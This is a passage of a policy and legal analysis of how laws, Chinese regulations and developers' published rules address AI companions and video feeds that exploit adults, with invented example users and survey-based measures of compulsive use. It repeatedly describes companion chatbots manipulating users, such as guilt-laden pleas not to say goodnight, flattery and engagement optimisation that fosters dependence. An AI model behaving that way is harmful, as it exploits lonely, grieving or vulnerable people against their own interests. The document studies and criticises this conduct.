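| California SB 243 | Self-harm protocol; notice where a reasonable person might think the chatbot is human | Notice that the chatbot is AI; break reminders every three hours; limits on sexual content |
| Washington House Bill 2225 | Self-harm protocol; notice that the chatbot is not human | Ban on manipulative engagement techniques |

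Washington's list of manipulative techniques includes simulating distress, loneliness or guilt when a user wants to end a conversation. The sad goodbye in the example fits that description almost exactly, but the ban protects only minors, and the man is an adult. In New York, he would get a notice every three hours that he is not talking to a human, which he already knows.

An earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals and other features that encourage heavier use. Legislators removed that requirement. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after industry representatives won substantial changes to the bill, such as exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

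Campaigners have concentrated on children too. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, cites internal research by Replika which found that its heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as terminal illness, divorce or job loss. Yet the report's model state law is meant to protect "kids" from manipulative chatbots. JCOTS classes three of the four congressional chatbot proposals it reviews as specific to minors. The fourth mainly concerns chatbots advertised as if they had professional licences.

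JCOTS's recommendations to Virginia would do more for adults. They include break reminders every two hours, a summary of use at the end of each session, and a ban on designs that make leaving a chat harder than staying. By default, the model would limit flattery, and users would have to opt in to intimate features or follow-on questions. An assessor could check most of these measures from the product alone, without deciding which users were vulnerable.

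Enforcement may be weak even where a state law covers adults. New York leaves enforcement to the attorney general, while SB 243 also lets people sue if a violation injures them. JCOTS warns that attorneys general often lack resources and have many other consumer problems to handle. Attorneys general can also use general consumer law, as Florida did when it sued OpenAI in June 2026 over claims about ChatGPT's medical expertise.

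### The free speech objection

A state that tried to extend Washington's ban to adults would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits government restrictions on speech. Courts have not settled how far the amendment protects a feed's ranking or a chatbot's replies.

The leading case on feeds is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority reasoned that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards. The Court did not decide whether this also applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. A feed that ranks purely by predicted watch time may therefore have less First Amendment protection than one with editorial standards, though most large platforms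 combine the two approaches.

California's SB 976 restricts personalised "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, asked the courts to block the law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court left the feed restrictions in place but blocked a separate rule on displaying "like" counts. The court held that whether an algorithm is expressive depends on each platform's facts, so NetChoice could not argue the point for all its members together. A platform that brings its own case may have to explain how it ranks posts, which would be useful to an assessor.

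Companions also raise the question of whether a machine's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long use of a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. JCOTS also identifies the right to receive speech as a possible obstacle to state chatbot laws, but says it is too early to know whether anyone will sue on that basis.

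An adult's right to listen is much harder to overcome than a child's. If a companion's replies are protected speech, a ban on sad goodbyes restricts a message because of its content. The state would then have to show that the ban is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts accept that protecting children can be such an interest, although the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors in 2011. For adults, the state would have to justify deciding which messages are good for someone who may want a companion that says it misses them.

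Two Supreme Court precedents weigh against the state. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Court rejected a law that kept books from adults because they might corrupt the young. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it held that the government may not silence speech merely because it fears the speech will persuade people. A state could argue that manipulation exploits a weakness instead of persuading, but it would need evidence.

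Some rules for adults are easier to defend under the First Amendment. It does not protect false commercial claims, and courts are more lenient towards laws that make companies disclose plain facts, such as that a chatbot is not human. Rules about a product's functions are also easier to defend than rules about its messages. For example, a state could require a button that ends a conversation at once without regulating what the companion says before then.

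### China's rules on companion systems

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI interaction on 27 December 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the draft's impact would depend on whether it covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The regulator and four other agencies issued the final Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July.

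The final Measures are narrower than the draft. They apply to services that simulate human personality and communication to provide "continuous" emotional interaction, a qualification missing from the draft's definition. They exclude customer service, work assistants and similar tools, unless these involve such interaction. A general chatbot that a man consults every night about his divorce is a borderline case. The Measures are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

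Several provisions protect adults directly:

- **Manipulation.** Article 8 bans using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests.
- **Dependence.** The same article bans pandering to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships.
- **Service goals.** Under Article 10, providers may not make it a goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.
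- **Reminders.** Article 18 requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must also display a prominent notice that the content comes from AI.
- **Leaving.** When a user asks to exit, Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly. The provider may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction.

The two-hour reminder in Article 18 has its own sentence and applies to any continuous use, although Latham & Watkins' summary ties it to signs of dependence.

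To apply Article 8, an assessor still needs evidence of what happened to the user, such as an unreasonable decision or damaged relationships. Under Article 10, the assessor looks at the company instead. A plan to increase dependence would breach it, but a target for longer sessions might not, since a provider can say it wants people to enjoy the service. Article 19 is the easiest to apply to the sad goodbye. It covers requests made by typing a keyword, so if "goodnight" counts as a request to leave, the transcript could be enough evidence. The assessor would not have to measure how long the man stayed or whether staying harmed him.

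The Measures require providers to give older people guidance on healthy use and clear risk warnings, but they have no separate category for other vulnerable adults. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise the Measures for using a single criterion to define vulnerable groups and propose adding a person's mental condition. That would cover a depressed forty-year-old, but providers would have to find out who is depressed, which raises problems of accuracy and privacy. Article 18 already raises similar problems because it expects providers to notice dependence.

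Providers must also intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact if a user of any age is clearly at risk of suicide or faces a major financial loss. Some adults would welcome this, but others might stop confiding in the companion if they knew the provider might call a relative.

Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) compares the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws. In Xin's account, the American approach lets adults decide what kind of relationship they want with an AI and leaves them to accept the consequences, and the law intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach is based on the view that users are vulnerable, and it tries to build social values into the product. The contrast fits these companion laws well, but it understates the protection that American consumer law gives adults, since the FTC has long acted against sellers who exploit susceptible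 ones.

The fines are small, at up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for a serious breach, or 200,000 yuan if the breach harms someone's life or health. The authorities can also suspend new registrations or order a provider to stop the service, which would matter far more to a large company. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service, so regulators receive some evidence without opening an investigation.

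Video feeds come under a separate regulation on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. It covers adults, forbids algorithmic models that induce addiction or excessive spending, and requires providers to let users turn personalised recommendations off.

### Developers' own rules

Some AI developers publish standards for their models that are stricter than American law. Anthropic uses its January 2026 constitution to train its general-access Claude models. Under the constitution, Claude should not flatter users or optimise for engagement or reliance, and should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about someone's wellbeing is engaging. Businesses that build products on Claude may not direct it to manipulate users against their own interests.

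Claude's constitution accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Its example is someone who wants a piece of code but doesn't want to learn how to write it. This standard is close to the distinction between heavy and compulsive use. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while helping the person find other sources of support.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, also rules out flattery and psychological manipulation. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting real-world ties, which discourages responses that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the model. The section has the highest level of authority, so neither businesses nor users can override it. ChatGPT is therefore not supposed to offer an adult an exclusive relationship, even if the adult sincerely wants one, although no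 American law requires OpenAI to refuse.

Under either document, a model that made a user feel guilty for saying goodnight would be misbehaving. An assessor would need the transcript, but would not have to show that the user was vulnerable or stayed in the conversation. A provider's own reviewer can apply the standard this way and ask for the model to be retrained.

Outsiders have much less power, because these documents are not laws and a user probably cannot sue over a breach. The FTC could treat a false public promise as deceptive, as it has often done with privacy policies. However, both companies describe how they want their models to behave and acknowledge that training is imperfect, so a few manipulative replies would not show deception. The FTC's case would be much stronger if a company told the public that it did not optimise for engagement while its engineers rewarded the model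 for longer sessions.

These rules also bind only the companies that write them. A small companion app that runs on an openly available model may have no published standard, in which case the assessor would have to rely on the law.

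## Deciding which adults count as vulnerable

Developers' own rules protect every user, but a case under EU law can depend on whether the user counts as vulnerable. Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act applies only if the user is vulnerable, and consumer law sometimes lets an assessor judge a practice by its effect on a vulnerable group. A companion system's plea to stay might sway the average newly widowed person even if a reasonably careful adult would ignore it.

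Lawyers define a vulnerable adult by personal traits, by circumstances, or by the power a company has over all its users. Four invented people, all in their forties, show how much the choice matters:

- A widow lost her husband two months ago and talks to a companion app until two in the morning.
- A nurse sleeps badly between night shifts and watches videos for forty minutes after resolving to stop.
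- A former gambler is eight months into recovery from gambling disorder, and his video feed has started showing him clips of people winning bets.
- A lonely man has let his friendships lapse and spends his evenings with a companion. He says he is happy this way, and he means it.

### Personal traits

Article 5(3) of the consumer directive protects a clearly identifiable group of people who are particularly vulnerable to a practice or product because of their "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity".

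Gambling disorder is a recognised psychiatric diagnosis, so the former gambler can plausibly claim a mental infirmity, although a trader might argue that he has recovered. The other three would probably have to rely on credulity. In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the Commission uses "credulity" neutrally to mean being easily influenced by a particular practice, and accepts that any consumer might qualify. The lonely man could qualify if he believes his companion's messages about missing him. The Commission also says that vulnerability can depend on a person's situation, which would help the widow, but courts do not have to follow the guidance.

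Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act uses a different list, covering vulnerabilities that people have "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret a "specific" situation as a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group, such as people in extreme poverty. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count, but the guidelines exclude loneliness and "grievances" because anyone may experience them. "Grievances" may be a slip for "grief", which would be excluded for the same reason. The widow and the lonely man therefore fall outside Article 5(1)(b).

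The former gambler might fall within it. The guidelines describe disability as a long-term impairment that, together with other barriers, hinders someone's participation in society, and a severe gambling disorder could fit. If he is also deep in debt, that could count as a specific economic situation. But the Commission adds that the susceptibility must result from belonging to the protected group. An advertisement for an expensive loan may well exploit his debt, whereas clips of winning bets exploit his urge to gamble, which he would have even if he owed nothing.

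A feed can exploit a protected group without labelling anyone as a member. The Commission's guidelines give the example of an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. By contrast, the Commission considers phone models and travel habits too loosely connected to poverty. An assessor who finds no "in debt" label in a company's data should therefore check whether the signals the company does use serve the same purpose.

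### Circumstances

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend the directive's list. Its Article 5(3) would replace infirmity with disability, keep age and credulity, and add "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, the Commission borrowed this phrase from the directive's rules on aggressive practices. Under those rules, whether a trader exploited a misfortune is already one factor in deciding whether a practice is aggressive. The proposal would also use misfortune to decide whose reactions an assessor considers under the general test of unfairness.

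Sibony and colleagues welcome the change as a recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from categories such as age and disability. The change clearly helps the widow, because bereavement is a misfortune and few people would find it odd to say that recent grief can impair judgment.

The nurse has a weaker case, because night shifts are an ordinary part of working life and it is awkward to call them grave. But under the wording, gravity depends on the effect on judgment, and severe sleep loss does impair judgment. She might then be vulnerable at one in the morning but not at noon, so an assessor would have to consider when she uses the app as well as who she is.

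The new list may protect the former gambler slightly less well, because "disability" usually implies a lasting impairment, while "infirmity" is vaguer. If he copes well with daily life, he may have to argue that his recovery is itself a circumstance serious enough to impair his judgment about gambling.

The condition of impaired judgment also excludes a common form of exploitation. The lonely man may judge accurately that he has nobody else to talk to and that the companion is pleasant company. But he is susceptible because he has few alternatives, which makes it easier for the app to keep him talking or charge him more, just as the only shop in a village can charge more. Article 5(3) would not cover him unless his loneliness had also affected his thinking.

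An assessor may have to show two impairments. Article 5(3) applies only if the person's circumstances impair their judgment. Distortion is material only if the practice itself also impairs the decision of the average person in those circumstances. A provider could blame the widow's late nights on her grief alone, so the assessor would need evidence that the app's pleas contributed.

### Structural vulnerability

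*EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (Helberger, Lynskey and colleagues, 2021), a report for BEUC, proposed a much broader approach, which BEUC's *Digital fairness for consumers* sums up as "structural, architectural and universal vulnerability". Companies know far more about consumers than consumers know about them. They also design the setting in which people choose, and can keep changing it until it works. Because this applies to everyone who uses such services, the report introduced a legal concept, "digital asymmetry", to describe the relationship between company and consumer. A related article by Helberger and co-authors extends vulnerability in digital markets to "most if not all consumers".

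All four adults qualify as vulnerable, and so does the nurse's contented neighbour who watches videos on holiday. The nurse's case is the best argument for this approach. Her past behaviour is enough for her video app to predict that cooking clips will hold her attention longest after midnight. It needs no data on her job or her tiredness. A list of traits would miss her, and a test based on circumstances might too, even though the app can exploit this weakness every night.

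### What a wide definition costs

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, has estimated how many people a wide definition of vulnerability covers. Its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly if a firm does not take appropriate care. The FCA groups the causes into four "drivers", and its *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025) of 17,950 adults estimated how many had at least one characteristic under each.

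| Driver | Main characteristics | UK adults in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Conditions that greatly limit daily activities, or cancer, multiple sclerosis or HIV | 9% |
| Life events | Bereavement, job loss, relationship breakdown and similar events in the past year | 20% |
| Resilience | Low ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks | 26% |
| Capability | Low financial knowledge or confidence, poor digital skills, learning difficulties | 17% |

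Some people appear under several drivers, and 49% of adults, or 26.4 million people, had at least one characteristic. This total depends on which characteristics researchers count. The FCA added several in 2022, including low emotional resilience and poor English. Under its older list, the 2024 figure would have been 44%, about 2.7 million fewer people.

The survey also suggests that age is a poor guide to vulnerability among adults. The FCA found at least one characteristic of vulnerability in 53% of people aged 18 to 24 and 41% of those aged 65 to 74. The true gap may be slightly smaller, because the survey under-represents people who are rarely online, many of whom are old.

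An assessor can learn only a little about who is at risk from a category that includes half of all adults. Suppose a companion app has a million adult users, 490,000 of them vulnerable by the FCA's definition, and 1,000 users come to serious harm. The overall risk is 1 in 1,000. Even if everyone harmed were in the vulnerable group, the risk within that group would be only about 1 in 490, roughly double. If a narrower definition covered 20,000 users and still included everyone harmed, the risk within the group would be 1 in 20. In practice, a narrow definition would miss some of the people harmed, and an assessor has to weigh that against the benefit of identifying a smaller group at higher risk.

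The breadth of the definition causes the FCA less trouble because the FCA expects firms to help vulnerable customers get outcomes as good as other people's, and it describes vulnerability as a spectrum of risk. A bank can act on that by writing clearer letters or training its staff to notice distress, which does little harm if a customer turns out not to need it. But a rule that barred vulnerable adults from using a companion system after midnight would restrict about half the adult population, including many people who are managing well.

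### How the four adults compare

The FCA's definition has no legal force over feeds or companions, but it makes a useful comparison.

| Person | Consumer directive | AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Digital Fairness Act, Article 5(3) (proposed) | Structural vulnerability | FCA drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widow | Possibly, as credulous or under the 2021 guidance | No | Probably, if grief impairs her judgment | Yes | Yes, because of a recent bereavement |
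| Nurse | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly, if exhaustion impairs her judgment | Yes | Not for poor sleep alone |
| Former gambler | Probably, as a mental infirmity | Possibly, as a disability | Probably | Yes | Probably, since addiction is a listed health characteristic |
| Lonely man | Only if credulous | No | Unlikely | Yes | Not for loneliness alone |

If the man is only lonely, he counts as vulnerable only under the structural definition, which would cover him even if he had a full social life. Under other definitions, loneliness can contribute if it comes with low emotional resilience or becomes serious enough to impair judgment. His contentment does not show that his judgment is sound, because people can be happy with decisions they made badly. But an assessor needs more than disapproval of how he spends his evenings to show that he decided badly.

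Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act could still protect the lonely man, but only if an assessor proved its other conditions.

### What the provider has to know

Most of these rules also depend on what the provider knew or could have foreseen, because it cannot adapt its conduct to a weakness it has no way to anticipate.

Article 5(3) of the consumer directive protects groups that a trader can reasonably foresee would be particularly vulnerable to a practice. The trader does not have to know that any particular widow is grieving. The proposal will probably keep this foreseeability condition because, according to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, the proposal carries over the substance of the directive's general clause. Companion providers would often meet the condition. Replika, for example, knew from its internal research that its heavy users tended to be in personal difficulty, so it could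 reasonably have foreseen that some users would be grieving.

The directive's rules on aggressive practices set a stricter test for exploiting a misfortune, because the trader must be aware of it. The widow has told her companion app that her husband died, but the provider may argue that no employee read the message. That defence would be weak if the provider had built the app to remember such details and use them in later conversations. A video feed, by contrast, may respond to changes in her viewing without storing anything that identifies bereavement.

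The AI Act's guidelines focus on whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable steps to prevent it. The Commission says a provider may be unable to foresee that someone will become depressed because of events in their personal life that it doesn't know about and that are unconnected with their use of the system. This exception will usually help providers of feeds more than providers of companions. The widow's grief began outside the app, but she discusses it there every night, which makes it harder for the provider to argue that her grief was unknown to it or unconnected with her use.

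Article 13 of the Digital Fairness Act proposal would ban personalised pricing that is reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that traders would not have to process extra personal data to find this out, which narrows the ban.

Suppose a companion app's pricing software has learned to charge €18 a month instead of €12 to people who often send messages after midnight. If 10,000 people pay the higher price and 40% of them are vulnerable, the provider can be almost sure that it is overcharging about 4,000 vulnerable people. But it does not know with reasonable certainty that any particular person is vulnerable, because each is more likely not to be. If Article 13 requires certainty about the individual, as its wording suggests, the provider can keep charging the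 higher price, and it has a reason not to investigate which users are vulnerable.

Requiring providers to identify vulnerable adults would also create privacy problems. CCIA's *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), an account of a discussion hosted by a trade association for technology companies, warns that businesses would have to collect or infer more about people's circumstances, including their health or sexual orientation, to recognise temporary vulnerability. The industry has an obvious interest in this argument, but the risk is real, and few people would want a video app to keep a record of who is grieving, even for their own protection.

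Asking which groups are foreseeably vulnerable avoids much of this difficulty. A provider can consider who is likely to be using a companion system at two in the morning and remove messages pleading with users to stay for everyone at that hour, without having to identify the widow among them. Users who are merely awake late lose very little.

### The missing ban on exploitative advertising

Companies are most likely to profit from recognising a weakness through advertising. The European Commission's 2025 consultation covered targeted advertising that exploits "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states", according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025). The Commission's summary of the final text, *Digital Fairness Act Proposal*, still lists "unfair personalisation targeting their vulnerabilities" among the problems the law would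 tackle.

Yet the proposal contains no general ban on such advertising. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included one, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found that it is missing from Article 12, which covers only profiling-based advertising that targets people the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be minors, or that uses especially sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation.

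Article 12 helps the former gambler if an advertiser uses a record of his diagnosis to show him betting offers. His case is harder if the software has only recorded that he lingers on sports clips late at night, because the advertiser may deny that viewing habits are health data. Bereavement is not on the list of sensitive data, so an advertisement that uses the widow's loss to sell her expensive sessions with a psychic would not breach Article 12 for that reason alone. An assessor would have to use the general rules on unfair practices and prove that their additional conditions are met.

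### Whether the gravity condition is too strict

Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), criticises the proposal's approach under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough". Domínguez de Olazábal argues that money worries, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure, and that companies can observe this and adapt. According to Computer Weekly's *EU law could usher in transformative change to digital ecosystems*, EDRi assumes that vulnerability is inherent to the digital environment.

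The criticism is persuasive for systems that adapt to individuals. A company can profit from a small weakness if it finds the right moment, even if nothing serious is happening then. The nurse might resist the next clip on six nights out of seven and still lose many hours of sleep over a year.

One objection is that if everyone is vulnerable, nobody gets extra protection. A regulator with a limited budget still has to choose between the widow's complaint and the neighbour's. CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, argues that the EU already has a mature framework built on defined characteristics, which gives companies something definite to check. A consultation response published in the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Public consultation* takes the middle view that all consumers may be vulnerable from time to time, but certain groups may need targeted protection.

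Supporters of structural vulnerability can answer that they do not need a special category because they want to raise the standard for everyone. BEUC would redefine the average consumer to reflect the potential vulnerability of all consumers online. A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, recommends making it a breach of professional diligence to exploit digital vulnerability or asymmetry. Either change would let an assessor challenge the nurse's feed without first proving that she was exhausted.

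That answer works for a general ban on manipulation but not for Article 13. If every consumer counted as vulnerable there, the article would ban all harmful personalised pricing, and the Commission would do better to say so openly. The gravity condition also makes more sense when a rule would take away something other adults want, because it limits the restriction to people with a strong need for protection.

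An assessor can sometimes judge a case without deciding whether the person belongs to a vulnerable group. Under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the Commission normally has authorities consider an average individual in the targeted group, but it allows them to examine a specific person's case when manipulation is highly personalised. For the widow, this would mean comparing the app's messages with what she had told it, and asking whether they would have worked if she had not been grieving. The assessor would need access to her conversations and good evidence of her state of mind.

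## Measuring vulnerability and compulsive use in adults

An assessor who needs to know the widow's state of mind can ask her, study how she uses the app, or have software analyze the messages she writes in it. All these methods can mislead, partly because researchers designed most available questionnaires to study populations, not to decide individual cases.

### What psychiatrists recognise

Psychiatrists recognise very few behavioural addictions. Gambling disorder appears in both the American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5-TR, and the World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11. ICD-11 also includes gaming disorder, which DSM-5-TR lists only as a condition for further study. *Bullying, cyberbullying, and social network addiction among adolescents* points out that neither recognises social media addiction as a separate disorder. They also have no diagnosis for dependence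 on an AI companion.

Some experts think this is too cautious. One told Scientific American that it is now appropriate to say social media addiction exists. But Gunschera et al. (2026) warn that researchers who look for symptoms resembling those of substance addiction may treat normal behaviour as an illness.

The rules on compulsive use do not require a diagnosis. A medical record could establish that the former gambler had a gambling disorder, but no equivalent record exists for the nurse who keeps watching videos after deciding to stop. Her assessor has to rely on weaker evidence, usually starting with a questionnaire.

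### The Bergen scale

The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale consists of six questions about the past year. People answer each from 1 ("very rarely") to 5 ("very often"), which gives a total between 6 and 30. The questions follow a model of addiction that *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes* divides into six components:

- **Salience:** spending a lot of time thinking about social media or planning to use it.
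- **Tolerance:** feeling an urge to use it more and more.
- **Mood modification:** using it to forget personal problems.
- **Relapse:** trying to cut down and failing.
- **Withdrawal:** becoming restless or troubled when unable to use it.
- **Conflict:** using it so much that work or studies suffer.

Researchers disagree about what score indicates a problem. Many use a total of 19, which, according to *Psychometric Properties of Three Simplified Chinese Online-Related Addictive Behavior Instruments*, comes from a study of 5,961 Hungarian adolescents. Others use 18, though *Examining the relationship between problematic social media use and caffeine use disorder* notes that no cut-off has been universally validated. *Social media addiction in five major mental disorders* instead counts how many of the six questions are answered with at least a 3. Its liberal rule requires four, and its conservative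 rule requires all six.

These rules can classify the same person differently. The nurse's answers in the table are invented: 5 for relapse, 4 for conflict, and 1 or 2 for everything else.

| Answers | Total | 18 or more | 19 or more | Liberal rule | Conservative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 on every question | 18 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 on four questions, 1 on two | 14 | No | No | Yes | No |
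| 5, 5, 5, 2, 2, 1 | 20 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The nurse: 5, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 15 | No | No | No | No |

The nurse scores below every threshold, even though she very often tries and fails to cut down and her work suffers. Only the relapse question comes close to measuring whether people continue against their own considered wish. An assessor interested in compulsive use should therefore look at the answer to that question as well as the total score.

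*Social media addiction* cites a study in which young adults' scores on the scale changed little over three months, with a reliability coefficient of 0.86 out of a possible 1. But this consistency does not show that a threshold derived from Hungarian teenagers identifies adults who have lost control.

Time spent is not a reliable sign of addiction either, as *When time slows down* notes.

### People who call themselves addicted

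A simpler approach is to ask people whether they are addicted. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood tested this in 2025 with 380 American Instagram users, whose average age was 44. According to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, including 5% who agreed substantially, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. That 2% is about eight people, so the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 4%, still far below 18%.

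Anderson and Wood suggest that news coverage may encourage people to see a habit as an addiction. Over three years, they found 4,383 American news articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". In a second group of 824 users, they also prompted some to think of their use as an addiction. Those users felt less in control of their use and blamed both themselves and the platform more.

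These results weaken evidence from complaints and testimony, especially when people come forward after publicity about addictive apps. They do not discredit self-report altogether, because the symptoms were also self-reported in a survey. Someone who says "I'm addicted to Instagram" may mean that they use it more than they would like, which is closer to compulsive use than several of the Bergen questions are. An assessor would do better to ask, before anyone mentions addiction, whether the person has tried to stop in the past month and what happened.

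The 2% figure also depends on the sample and the threshold. *Physical activity and social media addiction* cites a meta-analysis of 51 studies that put social media addiction among university students at 18.4%. Students may in fact have more trouble with social media than Instagram users in their forties, but the ninefold gap is a good reason not to apply either figure to a particular app's users.

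### Gambling and loneliness

Questionnaires about gambling are better established. The Problem Gambling Severity Index has nine questions about the past 12 months, such as whether people bet more than they could afford, went back another day to win back losses, borrowed money to gamble or felt guilty. Each answer scores from 0 ("never") to 3 ("almost always"), for a maximum of 27. A score of 1 or 2 indicates low risk, 3 to 7 moderate risk, and 8 or more problem gambling. *Problem gambling screens*, a guide from Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, notes that someone can gamble heavily and still score 0, so the index distinguishes heavy gambling from harmful gambling.

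Researchers designed the Problem Gambling Severity Index for the general population, tested it in a survey of more than 3,000 Canadians and recommended a score of 8 as the threshold for problem gambling, according to the Gambling Commission. Estimates still vary with how researchers collect the answers. SBC News (2026), a trade publication, reports that an NHS survey found problem gambling in 1% of adults in 2024, while the Commission's own survey found 2.7%. The Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain* has since put the 2025 figure at 2.4%, or about 1.3 million adults. The Commission attributes much of the difference to interviewers, because people report fewer problems when someone else asks the questions. Assessors asking users about late-night conversations with a companion system should therefore probably let them answer without an interviewer.

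The former gambler's score on the index depends on when he is surveyed. He stopped eight months ago, so the past 12 months still include four months of gambling, and he may score above 8. If he stays in recovery for another four months, he would no longer get the questions, which are only for people who have gambled in the past year, even though clips of people winning bets may tempt him as much as ever.

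Many surveys measure loneliness with a three-item version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. People say how often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. "Hardly ever" scores 1, "some of the time" 2 and "often" 3, so totals run from 3 to 9. Researchers often count 6 or more as lonely, but this is a convention, not a clinical threshold. The scale's developers tested it on middle-aged and older Americans and found that its results closely matched those of the full 20-item version.

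Using a companion system can distort a person's answers to questions about loneliness. A lonely man might say he hardly ever lacks companionship because he talks to the system every evening, so his low loneliness score would partly reflect the product under investigation. An assessor could ask separately about human company, but should not assume that he wants more of it.

Loneliness is also too common to identify a small group at risk. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025) cites official statistics showing that 7.1% of British adults were chronically lonely in 2023. It also reports a survey of 750 people in which nearly 1 in 20 relied on AI for emotional support, but only 1 in 50, or about 15 people, had chosen to spend time with an AI companion instead of a real person.

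### Dependence on AI companions

Measures of dependence on AI are newer and less settled. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that researchers often use "dependence", "addiction" and "reliance" interchangeably. The studies' questionnaires also often measure something different from what the researchers defined. More than half of the studies used university students.

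The LLM-D12, published in 2025, is one of the more widely adapted scales. It has twelve statements, six about relying on a model for decisions and tasks and six about treating it as a companion. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) describes the scoring for each statement, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"). The companion statements in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) include ones about sharing details of one's private life and feeling less alone. The widow could strongly agree with both and still sleep well and see her friends. The scale's developers accept that dependence, as they define it, is not necessarily harmful.

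Other scales have different limitations. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) presents one designed specifically for companions, but it measures emotional bonds, which may be harmless. Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026), in *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, offer a scale of only five items that separates emotional dependence from time spent. They tested it on 5,855 people but compared results across school stages, which suggests that many were students. The eight-item scale in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* has no clinical cut-off.

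The measure closest to what an assessor needs comes from Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 666 adult users of companion systems in China for *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*. Their measure has six items, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. Three concern behaviour: difficulty cutting down, distress when the companion is unavailable, and continued use despite harm. The other three concern the relationship: feeling understood, relying on the companion for emotional stability, and preferring it to talking with people.

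An assessor should score the relationship items and the behaviour items separately, because averaging all six can hide whether a person reports losing control. Suppose the lonely man scores 7 on each relationship item and 1 on each behaviour item, and someone who desperately wants to stop has the opposite scores. Both average 4, but only the second reports losing control.

Liu and colleagues do not claim a clinical threshold. They recruited through online communities for companion users, and 81% of their respondents were under 36. Their items are therefore better for comparing groups, such as users who receive pleas to stay and users who do not, than for judging whether an individual, such as a middle-aged widow, is dependent.

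### Signals in usage data

Questionnaires depend on people agreeing to answer and answering accurately. Usage records cover every user. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) already requires online gambling operators in Britain to monitor theirs for seven kinds of indicator of harm from the moment a customer opens an account. These are spending, patterns of spending, time spent, gambling behaviour, contact from the customer, use of gambling management tools, and signs in the account such as failed deposits.

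Several of these have plausible equivalents in feeds and companions, although the suggestions in the table still need testing.

| Gambling indicator | Video feed | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Late-night play and longer sessions | Watching later than the person usually sleeps | Conversations that run later each week |
| Chasing losses | Reopening the app minutes after closing it | Returning soon after saying goodbye |
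| Repeated time-outs or changes to limits | Overriding a time limit the user set | Deleting the companion and then restoring it |
| Customer mentions harm | Complaining about being unable to stop | Telling the companion about missed work or lost sleep |
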